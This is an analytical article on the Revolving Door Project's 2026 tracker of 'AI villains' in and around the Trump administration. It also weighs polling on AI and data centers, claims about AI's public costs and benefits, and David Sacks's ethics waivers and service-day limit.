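# The Revolving Door Project's list of "AI villains"

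## What the Revolving Door Project published, and who it is

The Revolving Door Project is an advocacy group in Washington that scrutinizes the people whom US presidents appoint to the executive branch. Its name refers to the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts affect. On 9 July 2026 the group published a web page called "AI Villains and the Trump Administration", with a profile of each person it accuses. Most of these people run or finance artificial intelligence companies, and several have held posts under President Donald Trump. The group blames them for a federal policy that, in its view, serves the AI industry at the public's expense.

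In the four-sentence introduction to *AI Villains And The Trump Administration*, the Revolving Door Project writes that the federal government shares the tech industry's vision of AI "embedded everywhere", that this displaces human thought and labor and strains the environment, and that there is little proof that AI is worth its cost to the American public. It faults the country's leaders for never pausing over the "hundreds of billions poured into AI investment". It does not separate public money from private money there, and the difference is large. In January 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, with its partners OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The State Department's Pax Silica initiative is meant to bring $4 trillion of investment into energy, minerals and chip supply chains. By the Revolving Door Project's own account, the United States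 has pledged $250 million of that.

Fletcher Calcagno explained more of the reasoning in the Revolving Door Project's launch newsletter, *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026). Calcagno grants that reasonable people could disagree about where to build data centers, whether Washington should overrule state AI laws, and whether AI companies should pay the creators whose work they train on, but objects that the administration has settled such questions by accepting Big Tech's "maximally irresponsible recommendations". Calcagno argues that understanding Trump's AI policy requires looking past the president to the "experts" around him. Calcagno describes the tracker as a compendium of the people behind "some of the least popular policy decisions" of the second term, but the newsletter cites no poll on the public backlash against AI.

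### Who is on the list

The Revolving Door Project launched the list in July with eight profiles. Calcagno's newsletter describes all of those people except Greg Brockman, whose profile went up the same day. The group added Antonio Gracias on 28 July, then Dean Ball and Jacob Helberg on 5 August. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Xaver Clarke, 2026) added Sergey Brin on 9 September, bringing the list to at least twelve.

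In the table, PCAST stands for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit.

| Person | Main position | Federal role in Trump's second term | Added (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder, Craft Ventures | White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026; co-chair of PCAST | 9 July |
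| Michael Kratsios | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | The same; also co-chair of PCAST | 9 July |
| Larry Ellison | Co-founder and chief technology officer, Oracle | Member of PCAST | 9 July |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla; founder, xAI | Head of DOGE until May 2025 | 9 July |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive, OpenAI | None | 9 July |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president, OpenAI | None | 9 July |
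| Chris Lehane | Chief global affairs officer, OpenAI | None | 9 July |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm | Member of PCAST; "unpaid intern" at DOGE | 9 July |
| Antonio Gracias | Founder, Valor Equity Partners | Head of DOGE's immigration task force | 28 July |
| Dean Ball | Head of strategic futures, OpenAI | Former White House adviser on AI | 5 August |
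| Jacob Helberg | Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs | The same | 5 August |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Google and Alphabet | Member of PCAST | 9 September |

The list is odd for a group that scrutinizes appointees, because only Kratsios and Helberg held a full-time federal post when the group listed them. Altman, Brockman and Lehane have held no such post under Trump. They and Ball, a third of the list, work for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The twelve include no executives of Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta or Anthropic, although Andreessen sits on Meta's board.

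Gracias is the hardest of the twelve to classify. The Revolving Door Project describes Gracias as a financier close to Musk whose firm has invested in SpaceX, Tesla, Neuralink and xAI, and raised $5.4 billion in January 2026 to buy Nvidia chips for xAI. At DOGE, Gracias led a task force that placed staff inside the Department of Homeland Security and pooled several agencies' data on immigrants. Gracias also led the work to revoke the Social Security numbers of more than 6,000 immigrants with parole status, a temporary permission to be in the country. This was a serious use of government power, but it was immigration enforcement. The group names no decision about AI policy that Gracias made or shaped, so the "AI" in the label is based on the investments.

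### What the posts, the laws and the committees are

Musk and Sacks both entered government as special government employees (SGEs), temporary federal officials who are expected to work at most 130 days a year and may keep outside jobs under looser ethics rules than regular staff. The arrangement lets agencies bring in expertise temporarily. Critics object that it also lets people make policy affecting companies they own. In 2025, the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and critic of Musk, pointed out that he ran DOGE while holding stakes in Tesla, SpaceX, X, xAI, the Boring Company and Neuralink.

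The 130-day limit counts days worked, not calendar days. Calcagno correctly observes that Sacks was still an SGE "well over 130 days after his appointment", but that does not by itself show a breach, since someone who works two days a week could stay all year.

The president appoints PCAST's members, who write reports and recommendations but cannot issue rules. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) counts 12 industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments among the council's 13 members. Its profile of Andreessen calls the council a "vessel" through which members can lobby the president without hiring lobbyists. Part of that sentence is a quotation, which the group attributes to its own older profile of Ellison.

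Much of the policy dispute concerns preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. Several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not settled on a national one, and AI companies would rather face a single set of rules. Congress can preempt state laws by statute. Fortune (2025) reported that the House passed a bill in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which a16z and OpenAI had supported, and that the Senate removed the moratorium after opposition from both parties. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot cancel state laws by order.

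Two super PACs, MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future, recur throughout the profiles. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. MAGA Inc. supports Trump. Leading the Future, founded in 2025 with money from a16z and from Brockman and his wife Anna, backs candidates of either party who favor the AI industry. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, come from Democratic and Republican politics respectively. In a statement that Fortune carried at the launch, they described a "vast force" trying to slow AI down and promised to be the "counterforce".

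### How the group builds a profile

Each profile starts with a name and a title, and the full template has five headings. "Industry Affiliation" covers jobs, board seats and investments. "Revolver/Government Experience" covers government positions. "Trump Admin Ties" lists donations, meetings and friendships. "Government Affairs" covers mostly federal lobbying, and "State Level Action" covers lobbying and lawsuits in states like California, New York and Illinois.

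Helberg's profile fills all five headings. It includes a job at the software contractor Palantir, a financial disclosure with 1,614 entries under "other assets and income", and an essay in favor of preemption. Other people fit the template badly, and the group drops headings or stretches them. Sacks, who ran AI policy from inside the White House, has no entry under "Trump Admin Ties". Kratsios's profile lists what the data company Scale AI spent on lobbying from 2021 to 2024 under "Government Affairs". He was managing director there between the two Trump administrations, so the figures describe a former employer's spending, not his actions in office. Gracias's profile lists SpaceX's lobbying under the same heading and names national security, broadband and space launches as the subjects.

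Much of the sourcing is sound. The group draws on lobbying reports, campaign donations, Helberg's ethics agreement and the codes Texas uses to report lobbyists' pay, all of which anyone can check. It relies on the press for what happened in private, citing Bloomberg on a16z's influence in the White House, Axios on Lehane's visits there, The Wall Street Journal on the origins of Leading the Future, and The Washington Post on Helberg's dinners for legislators and technology executives. The group repeats these accounts secondhand, and some rely on unnamed people. The claim that a16z's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, has a veto over AI proposals comes from one former White House official who spoke to Bloomberg.

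Some of the other sourcing is weaker. The Revolving Door Project quotes two software engineers to interpret OpenAI's motives, but does not connect either of them to OpenAI or to the officials involved. It does not report in any of the eight launch profiles that it asked the subject for comment. Where it gives OpenAI's side, it uses statements the company had made elsewhere.

There are also signs of haste. In its profile of Lehane, the Revolving Door Project puts the Brockmans' joint donations to Leading the Future at $25 million, about a third of the committee's funds. In its profile of Brockman, published the same day under Julian Scoffield's name, it says Brockman gave the committee "at least $50 million". Those figures cannot both have been right on 9 July. In Musk's profile, the project counts three state-level lawsuits involving xAI and then writes that the Justice Department sided with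 the company "in both". Errors like these do not discredit the project, but they are a reason to check the filings before repeating a number.

### What earns a place

The group gives no selection criteria. In its introduction, it promises to identify the individuals "in and around the administration" who are responsible for the "AI first" policy. Calcagno writes of people responsible for "crafting and delivering" unpopular decisions and, at the end of the newsletter, of those "most responsible for the AI encroachment". An outsider couldn't predict who comes next from these phrases. A seat on PCAST is not enough, since Oracle's Safra Catz and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also sit there and neither is among the twelve. Zuckerberg's absence is especially hard to explain, because Calcagno names him as one of three people who reportedly talked Trump out of regulating the most capable AI models.

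The phrases share the word "responsible". By listing someone, the group therefore concludes that the person caused something, before the reader has seen any evidence. Whether a given person brought about a given policy has to be settled case by case.

### The group behind it

Jeff Hauser founded the Revolving Door Project and directs it. It developed as a project of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. Its home page gives its purpose as making sure that executive branch appointees "serve the broad public interest". It covers companies mainly because of whom they hire, fund or lobby in government, and it applies the same method to housing, climate and antitrust, so "AI industry watchdog" doesn't fully describe it.

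The Revolving Door Project is hostile to corporate influence and clearly prefers that Democrats govern. *In Trump's D.C., the Swamp Runneth Over* (Iwayemi and Hauser, 2025), published in the liberal magazine *The American Prospect*, described Trump's administration as by far the most corrupt in American history. According to the group's staff page, Chris Lewis, a deputy research director, previously worked for the campaign arm of the House Democrats and two progressive watchdog groups. But the group is not part of the Democratic Party, and it puts real effort into criticizing Democrats. In January 2026, it and eleven other organizations wrote to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, to object that his chosen co-chairs for a Democratic commission on AI had ties to Big Tech. Since August it has also kept a tracker of former Biden officials who went to AI companies, and in a newsletter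 that month it argued that a future Democratic administration should not hire senior people from AI firms.

The "villains" page, launched in July, also recycles earlier work under a new label. The Revolving Door Project had been writing about AI in government since at least October 2025. In February 2026 it began a catalogue of the ways federal agencies use AI, in March it started another on harm to children from AI products, and in April it published a long attack on Sacks's record. Andreessen, Ellison and Musk already had entries in its series on "oligarchs" around Trump. The project had therefore already targeted four of the eight people on the page at launch.

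Few outlets covered the list. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, ran a story on the day of the launch, and Asia Times republished it. The story calls the group a "government watchdog", quotes its pages at length and quotes nobody else, so it adds no independent check. It also misstates one of the charges, describing Lehane's "reverse federalism" as a plan to shut down states' power to regulate AI. Under the plan as the group describes it, OpenAI supports mild laws in several large states until they add up to a national standard.

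### Five kinds of evidence

The profiles mix five kinds of facts that bear on influence in very different ways: offices held, money given, meetings attended, texts written, and outcomes changed.

Government posts are the easiest to verify because the government announces most of them. How much a post proves depends on its powers. Kratsios runs a White House office and Gracias directed staff who acted on people's records, whereas Ellison, as a member of PCAST, can only advise. Holding a post shows only that someone could have shaped a decision, not that they did.

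Financial records are the most exact evidence. The group's list of Helberg's donations in the 2024 election cycle runs from $1 million for MAGA Inc. down to $371 for a joint fundraising committee. These figures show whom a donor wanted in power but not what the donor got in return, and donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. Lobbying totals are also limited because they combine different subjects. Oracle has spent more than $11 million a year on federal lobbying since 2021, but the Revolving Door Project acknowledges that this covers plenty besides technology.

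A meeting alone proves access and very little else. Brockman was one of fifty American executives at a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince in November 2025, which is too little to infer a policy from. Lehane's visit in March 2025 is better evidence because Axios reported that it concerned a memo of OpenAI's priorities, including preemption of state AI laws. Readers can at least compare what the company asked for with what the government later did.

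Authorship ties a person to specific words. In 2024, Helberg and associates drafted an order to undo President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of the new term. But official texts have many authors. The group credits both Sacks and Kratsios with co-authoring the AI Action Plan, the White House's policy program of July 2025, and the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) states in a photo caption that Ball "primarily drafted" it. All three may deserve credit, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

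The most important claim, that someone changed policy, is also the hardest to establish, because it requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. The group says that Sacks wrote the December 2025 order against state AI laws, that a16z helped influence its contents, according to Bloomberg, and that OpenAI had written to the administration in favor of preemption. The evidence about Sacks and a16z concerns the order itself. The evidence about OpenAI is only that it sent a letter before the order was issued, and since Sacks and a16z were already pushing the same way, the order might well have come without the letter.

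The best candidate for a changed policy outcome is from May 2026, when Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to drop an order that would have regulated frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time. On 2 June Trump signed a milder order that lets companies volunteer their models for up to 30 days of government security checks before release. However, the group writes that Musk "allegedly" took part, and in its profile of Altman it reports that OpenAI backed the signed order and worked on it with the White House.

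## Public opinion of AI in 2026, and its measured costs and benefits

Two of the Revolving Door Project's claims do not depend on what anyone on its list did. Fletcher Calcagno says the administration's AI decisions are among its "least popular", and the project writes in its tracker that there is "little proof" that AI's value to the public comes close to its costs. Polls can test part of the first claim. Testing the second requires figures for both costs and benefits, which are much harder to find.

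### What Americans think of AI

Since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the latest round, from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares the result with earlier years.

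| More concerned than excited | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Most of the change happened between 2022 and 2023. Since then the national figure has hardly moved, but adults under 30 have gone from the least worried age group to one of the most worried. McClain and Park also report that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect it to increase the number.

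Pew's larger survey of 5,119 adults in February also found more pessimism than optimism. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16% a positive one. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

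Yet in the same survey, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter did so every day. Pew changed the wording of that question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

Some polls have found more favorable views of AI. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, from December 2025, found that 49% of Americans had a favorable view of AI, including 63% of men under 55. It also found strong support in both parties for more regulation, though how much more is less clear. In an Ipsos poll reported in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, 50% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI and 41% a minor one.

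### Data centers

People object to AI most strongly when its infrastructure would be built near them. In March, Gallup (2026) asked for the first time whether people favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. It found 71% opposed, including 48% strongly opposed, and 27% in favor. Three-quarters of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were opposed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), the same survey found far less opposition to a nuclear power plant.

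Other pollsters found less opposition, but most still found a majority opposed. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* put opposition at 65% in a survey of 3,200 adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* put it at 61% in a survey from 16 June to 19 July, up from 49% in one that ended in March. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed in the later survey.

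RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes one exception, a Politico poll in which 37% favored a local data center and 28% opposed it. About a third of people took neither side, whereas Gallup recorded only 3% without an opinion. Many Americans probably had no firm view and answered according to the format of the question. In Politico's follow-up questions, support fell to 23% if the data center added $5 a month to the household's energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

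In a January survey of 8,512 adults, reported in *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*, the Pew Research Center found that 39% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 4% thought they were mostly good. More people thought them good than bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%). The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (2025), polling with AP-NORC, found that 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 23% for air travel.

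Local resistance helped block or stall 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Revolving Door Project and the Climate and Community Institute, a progressive think tank. Stalled projects may still go ahead, and many do despite protests. In Saline, Michigan, where residents feared losing farmland, builders are at work on a $16 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, as Fox 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard* reported. Nationwide, developers started building $46.5 billion of data centers in the first three months of 2026, according to ConstructConnect's *Gallup Survey Finds Local Opposition to Data Centers as U.S. Construction Surges* (2026).

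New York went furthest when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on 14 July 2026 imposing a one-year halt on permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) explains that the state must use the year to study their environmental effects, and had 60 days to propose how communities should share in the benefits. By the figures Yau and colleagues use, a conventional data center needs 5 to 10 megawatts and a large AI one at least 100, so the order applies to large AI data centers but not to most others. In June the legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt limit, which Hochul had not signed by early August.

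President Trump accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

### Are these the "least popular" policies?

The polls above can't establish Calcagno's claim that the decision is one of the least popular of the term, because none of them compares it with Trump's tariffs, deportations and war with Iran.

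Questions about local data centers also measure something slightly different from views on national policy, since someone may reject a data center nearby and still want the country to build them. The closest thing to a national question comes from Morning Consult. According to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026), 45% said the United States should stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand, and 38% said it should keep building them and increase the supply. That seven-point lead is much smaller than the margin in Gallup's local question. AI Directory mentions a January survey in which 58% opposed fast-tracking data centers, but it doesn't name the pollster, and the question appears to have mentioned water use and pollution.

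None of these questions is about preemption, the policy at the center of the dispute, under which federal law would override state AI laws. Support for regulation doesn't show whether people favor preemption, because a person can want strict rules and prefer that Congress write them.

Plautz and Marshall (2026) report in *What do people know about data centers?* that views of data center projects swing when a poll associates them with President Trump. Some of the opposition may therefore reflect opinions of him.

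The Revolving Door Project makes more careful claims in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). It writes that most Americans are concerned about AI's growing role, which Pew's data support, and that 45% think the government does too little about AI's effects on children and young people. Calcagno could have made a similar, well-supported claim that the administration is promoting a technology that about half the country is worried about, and buildings that most people do not want near them.

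### David Sacks's explanation

David Sacks accepts that Americans distrust AI but denies that they came to distrust it on their own. In November 2025, while still at the White House, he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) sets out the argument that wealthy supporters of effective altruism are responsible. This movement urges donors to use evidence to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes, including AI escaping human control.

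Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of AI or a halt to it. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, mainly Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organization. Sacks also said that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

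The spending is real, but not all of it goes to propaganda. Weiss-Blatt's total includes efforts to study the risk as well as reduce it, and Open Philanthropy has paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The organization told Fortune that AI has "enormous potential" along with unprecedented risks. China and the United States differ in so many ways, from press freedom to recent economic growth, that the gap between them can't show what effect American donors have had.

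Public concern about AI jumped between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and warnings about human extinction reached a mass audience in 2023, so the timing doesn't show whether ChatGPT, the warnings or both caused the jump.

People's specific worries are better evidence, and they count against Sacks, because a campaign about superintelligent AI would be unlikely to make people anxious about their power bills. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people's fears are "not the ones the billionaires talk about", and the polls support him. Americans mention jobs, and 71% told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure. In the Politico poll, electricity costs ranked above job losses. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) likewise listed privacy, cybersecurity and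 bias, and described the doubts as common to both parties.

The message may still have made some people more likely to distrust the industry, but no one has measured that. Sacks has shown only that donors paid for the message and that the public is worried, not that one caused the other. The Revolving Door Project's argument about donations and policy often has the same gap.

### The "AI First" report

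*AI First*, published in June 2026, is the group's fullest attempt to describe what the government does for AI. Yau and colleagues argue that the government helps in three ways. It treats an AI race with China as a national priority, which means buying AI for the military and being lenient about the largest companies' market power. It loosens environmental rules and shapes the electricity system to favor data centers. It also subsidizes AI through tax breaks, grants and loans.

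Yau and colleagues list 27 federal policies in four tables and rate nearly all of them in dollar signs, from one for billions to four for trillions over the life of the policy. They base the ratings on news stories, government announcements and other groups' research. They don't build an economic model or add up the ratings.

The list is useful, but its dollar-sign ratings are not. The only policy with four dollar signs is the low corporate income tax rate, which benefits every profitable corporation in America. For a federal order that speeds up connections to the grid, Yau and colleagues rely on an estimate that each gigawatt of power brings a data center $10 to $12 billion in revenue. That revenue is not a cost to the public, or even the company's gain, since the company still has to pay for the chips, the building and the power. Yau and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the policies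 started under Biden, including the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor factories.

The tax figures are firmer. Yau and colleagues calculate that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta paid $49.7 billion less in federal income tax for 2025 than they would have at the full 21% rate. The report's summary lists Microsoft instead of Amazon. The data come from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, adds Tesla and finds that the four companies paid 4.9% of their $315 billion in US profits in tax.

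The public money going to AI is certainly less than this total. The institute's *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner) notes that some of the tax breaks predate Trump's time in office. Faster write-offs for equipment also delay part of the tax rather than cancel it, because a company that deducts the whole cost now has nothing left to deduct later. Gardner told Quartz that any company that spends on research or equipment will get substantial breaks. Still, big AI spenders collect an outsized share. Companies avoided over $200 billion in taxes in 2025, and Groz (2026) reports that six of them, mostly large technology firms, benefited most.

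Yau and colleagues document costs of AI but don't estimate its benefits, and they mostly describe the good uses as "few and far between". So they can't show that the costs exceed the benefits.

### Electricity, pollution and jobs

The costs are also less certain than they look, because many of the figures are forecasts. Data centers use an estimated 4 to 5% of US electricity today. Yau and colleagues quote an Electric Power Research Institute projection of 9 to 17% for 2030, a wide range that shows how uncertain future demand is.

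Household bills matter most to voters, but Yau and colleagues give no figure for how much data centers have added to the average bill. They explain that data centers can raise other customers' prices because they strain the grid and because utilities may offer them cheaper rates. Their $3 billion figure is the extra amount ratepayers might pay if the administration forced all 54 fossil fuel plants due for retirement to stay open. By their count, it had done so for six.

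The same scenario produces the report's most alarming number, "tens of thousands of excess deaths" for each year the plants stay open. In a footnote, the report divides the 54 plants' 2024 emissions, 132.3 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, by a published estimate of one death per 4,434 tons. The result is about 30,000 deaths, spread over the following 80 years. This calculation assumes that closing the plants would avoid all of their emissions, with no other fuel burned in their place. It also attributes those emissions to AI, although the plants serve other customers too.

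There is better evidence of harm already under way. Microsoft's emissions have grown by a third since 2020, according to Yau and colleagues. They also cite a study, done for a local environmental group, of a data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, that runs gas turbines on site. It estimated, using a model, that the added air pollution causes $53 million to $99 million in health damage a year. Nationally, gas-powered data centers could add 129 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year, but that figure is for what companies may build.

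The public is more certain than the experts about AI's effect on jobs. McClain and Park note that many economists warn of losses while others argue that AI creates work. The 71% who expect fewer jobs are predicting what will happen over the next 20 years, which is not evidence of losses so far.

### Investment, profits and productivity

The largest cloud companies invested over $560 billion in AI and data centers in 2024 and 2025 and reported $35 billion in revenue from it, according to an estimate by Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, cited by Yau and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair, since a data center finished in 2025 should earn money for years. But the chips inside last only two to six years under heavy use, so the companies cannot wait very long to recover their investment.

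Some of the same companies are doing very well overall. Quartz reported that Amazon's profit rose 45% in 2025, to $89 billion, while its federal tax bill fell from $9 billion to $1.2 billion. Amazon earns money from far more than AI, so these figures don't measure AI's value, but they do show that shareholders can gain a great deal in a year when the Treasury collects less from the company.

The public's benefit from AI depends partly on whether it makes people more productive, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Pew's February survey, 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since only 49% use chatbots, about six in ten users feel they benefit, though the survey did not measure their actual output. Yau and colleagues, however, cite articles in *Harvard Business Review* as evidence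 that AI can intensify work and that some of what it produces is "workslop", which looks like good work but does little to advance the task.

Company revenue also understates the benefit, because many people use chatbots for free. Neither Pew's survey nor *AI First* estimates the benefit in dollars.

On this evidence, the Revolving Door Project is right that there is little proof that AI's value to the public matches its costs. But in the same introduction, it calls the administration's policy a "colossal waste of resources", a much stronger claim that requires proof that the value falls short. The group has provided none. Much of the money is also a private bet on what AI will do later. If the bet fails, shareholders and lenders would probably bear most of the direct loss, though the public would still have given up the tax revenue and breathed the exhaust.

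## David Sacks and Jacob Helberg: officials with ties to the industry

David Sacks and Jacob Helberg both kept technology investments while they worked on federal AI policy. The White House gave Sacks conflict-of-interest waivers that let him work on matters that could affect the value of his holdings. Helberg has no such waiver and has certified that he stays out of matters that could affect the value of his.

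### Sacks's 130 days

Trump named Sacks White House AI and crypto czar on 5 December 2024, and Sacks started work around the inauguration on 20 January 2025. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. In March 2026 he left the czar post but stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Clarke dates the PCAST appointment to that month, more than a year too late. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) already listed the AI and crypto czar as a co-chair, and the American Institute of Physics profile *David Sacks* dates his appointment to 23 January 2025.

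As an SGE, Sacks could serve at most 130 days in any 365-day period. In a September letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members of Congress asked whether he had exceeded that limit. They noted that the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the executive branch's ethics rules, counts every day on which an SGE is paid or does more than trivial work. They calculated that Sacks would have reached day 130 on 29 May 2025 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day.

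According to Craft, he did neither. The firm said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar. This schedule could have kept him under the limit, but it also leaves room for undercounting. The lawmakers asked whether Sacks had taken meetings or answered emails for the White House while in California, because a day with enough of that work should count too. His spokesperson said he tracked his days carefully and was under the limit, according to The Shib Daily's *US Crypto Czar David Sacks Denies Exceeding Job Limit Amid Warren Probe*, which relayed a CNBC report. The White House has not published a list of the days it counted.

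DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down* reports that Sacks told Bloomberg when he left that he had "used up" his time. That would be odd if the count had restarted in January 2026, only nine weeks before he left. It makes sense if the count always covers the previous 365 days, which is the natural reading of the law. In that case Sacks, by his own account, reached the limit exactly, and a few uncounted days of work in California would have put him over it. But nobody has shown that there were any, so it remains unproven that he overstayed.

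### What the waivers allowed

Unlike regular employees, special government employees may take private pay for time they spend working for the government, so Sacks could keep earning money from Craft. He was still subject to section 208 of the federal criminal code, the main conflict-of-interest law. Section 208 bars officials from working on a "particular matter" that they know would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or finances that the law treats as theirs, such as a spouse's. Officials with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. The government can grant a waiver only if it finds that the investment is not substantial enough to affect their work.

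The White House gave Sacks one waiver for crypto and another for AI. White House counsel David Warrington signed the crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever reported that it covered any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". In ethics law, this phrase means matters that affect a whole class of companies, such as a rule for crypto exchanges, but not a contract or an enforcement case involving one exchange. There was little independent check on the decision, because Warrington worked for Trump, who wanted Sacks in the job and had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier.

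Fortune (2025), citing the waiver memo, reported that Sacks and Craft had disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. They had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks had held shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood. He also sold AI-related stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's company xAI. But he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to public documents cited in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025).

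That figure is less informative than it sounds because it combines Sacks's investments with his firm's, gives no dollar value, and counts "ties to AI", which many software companies had by 2025. A New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), reported the White House's view that Sacks was selling or had sold most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. He took no government salary.

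Two of Craft's investments matter more than the total because Sacks worked on policies that affect them. Clarke notes that Craft left BitGo, a crypto platform, only in 2026, so the firm owned part of a crypto company while Sacks, one of its partners, was shaping crypto policy. Craft also invested in Anduril, a defense contractor that stands to gain if the military uses more AI. The AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped write, recommends that it do so. Nobody has shown that Sacks chose either policy to help these companies. But such motives are almost impossible to prove, which is why section 208 applies to officials whether or not anyone can show a corrupt motive.

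Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous analysis behind them. She had also called the crypto waiver "graft" in TechCrunch's *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025). "Graft" is a strong word for an arrangement that the White House disclosed and approved in writing. Her criticism of the analysis is fairer. A partner at a venture capital firm has a financial interest in its whole portfolio, so selling shares in a few large companies removes only part of the conflict.

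Loizos dates the AI waiver to June 2025, while the Times dates both waivers to March. Sacks negotiated a major AI chip deal in May. If Loizos is right, Sacks did so without a waiver for his AI investments. Whether he broke section 208 would then depend on what he owned at the time and how directly the deal affected it.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

American companies need a federal license to export the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf, because US officials fear that China will get the chips or access to them. Clarke writes that Sacks negotiated a deal in May 2025 that allowed the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies. Clarke adds that a few weeks earlier, the head of the Emirati sovereign wealth fund had "deposited $2 billion" with World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company.

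"Deposited" is roughly accurate, but it makes the payment sound like a gift. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, used USD1 to buy a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance. USD1 is a digital token that World Liberty issues and promises to redeem for a dollar. Issuers of such tokens hold buyers' dollars in safe assets such as Treasury bills and keep the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. World Liberty could not keep the $2 billion, but the deal was still very valuable to a young company partly owned by the president's family.

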